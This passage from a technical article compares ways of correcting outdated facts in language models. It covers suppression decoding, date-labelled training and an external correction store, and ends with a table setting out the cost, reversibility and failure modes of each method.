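log score = log P(token | correction, question) − α × log P(token | old fact's subject and relation)

In the earlier decoding example, the news item left Cook with a probability of 0.55 and Ternus with 0.45. If the formula applies to the first token of each name and α = 0.2, Jung and colleagues' preferred setting, Ternus moves ahead with about 0.56. The adjustment needs to be gentle. On zsRE, accuracy on reworded questions rose from 89.8 per cent with no suppression to 94.8 with α = 0.2, but fell to 87.8 with α = 0.5.

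Most of the benefit therefore comes from supplying the new fact, and suppression adds about five points. Without the selector that picks out relevant corrections, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 99.7 to 46.1 per cent. LightEdit spent no time writing corrections into the weights, whereas AlphaEdit took almost 14 seconds per edit. LightEdit took 0.20 seconds to answer, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for most edited models, but searching the store of corrections takes more work as it grows.

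Suppression can also cause errors when the old answer is still right for an earlier date. If a user asks who led Apple in 2020, the selector may classify the correction about Ternus as relevant, and decoding then lowers the score of "Tim" even though the correct answer is Tim Cook. Jung and colleagues' three test sets don't measure this.

### Keeping both versions, with dates

None of these methods distinguishes a fact that has expired from one that was always wrong. For an expired fact, the developer could train the model on both versions and attach dates, as Clemente and colleagues suggested. The aim would be to make two probabilities high at once:

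P(Tim Cook | who led Apple in 2020?)

P(John Ternus | who leads Apple in December 2026?)

With dates attached, the old and new facts answer different questions, so making one more likely need not make the other less likely. Dates would also make old articles safer to replay. A profile that calls Cook chief executive contradicts a later announcement that names someone else, but labelling the profile 2020 and the announcement 2026 removes the contradiction.

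It is less certain whether models learn to use the labels. The most relevant evidence is Hossain and colleagues' test of real changes in who holds an office. When a model had learned both names, adding a date to the question usually made the newer name more likely, which suggests that models can at least partly link the two versions of a fact to time. But those models had learned the facts from ordinary training text, and dates didn't reliably help when they wrote freely.

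The Berkeley team came close to testing training on dated text. Its articles for In-place TTT included the date of the Wikipedia copy they came from, but the questions had no dates, so the scores can't show whether the model learned when each version was true. A direct test would be to train one model on dated versions and another on corrections without dates, then ask both who led Apple in 2020, who leads it in December 2026, and who leads it with no date given. The last question is the hardest for the model trained on dated versions, because it has to know today's date or treat the latest version as the default.

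### How the methods compare

The table describes each method as a way of correcting an outdated fact. "Undo" means removing one correction without losing later ones. If a method trains the weights as a whole, a developer can restore a saved copy, but this also removes everything the model learned after the copy was saved.

| Method | What changes | Cost | Undo | Effect on the old fact | Main failure |
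|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | The system prompt | Repeated testing, and a longer prompt for every question | Yes, by editing the text | Stays in the weights | Revisions damage answers that the tests don't cover |
| Fine-tuning with replay | All the weights, or a LoRA addition | Training on old text as well as new | No | Becomes less likely, but may be recoverable | Replayed text teaches the old answer again |
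| Self-distillation | The weights | About four times as long as fine-tuning | No | Little tested | A teacher that favours the old answer passes it on |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Several answers per question and a reliable grader | No | Becomes less likely; recovery untested | The model never produces the new answer, so it can't learn it |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Selected memory slots | Small updates, but the model needs memory layers | Perhaps, by restoring saved slots | Untested | Little evidence on contradictions |
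| Editing phrase memory | Stored vectors for short phrases | A calculation for each batch, in models with this memory | Largely, by switching off the changes | Survives and can return | New wording misses the edited phrases |
| External store | Text outside the model | A search and a relevance check for every question | Yes, by deleting the entry | Stays in the weights with a lower score | The search misses the correction or applies it to the wrong date |
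| Training on dated versions | The weights | Examples of both versions with dates | No | Kept for its own period, if training works | Questions without dates may still get the old answer |
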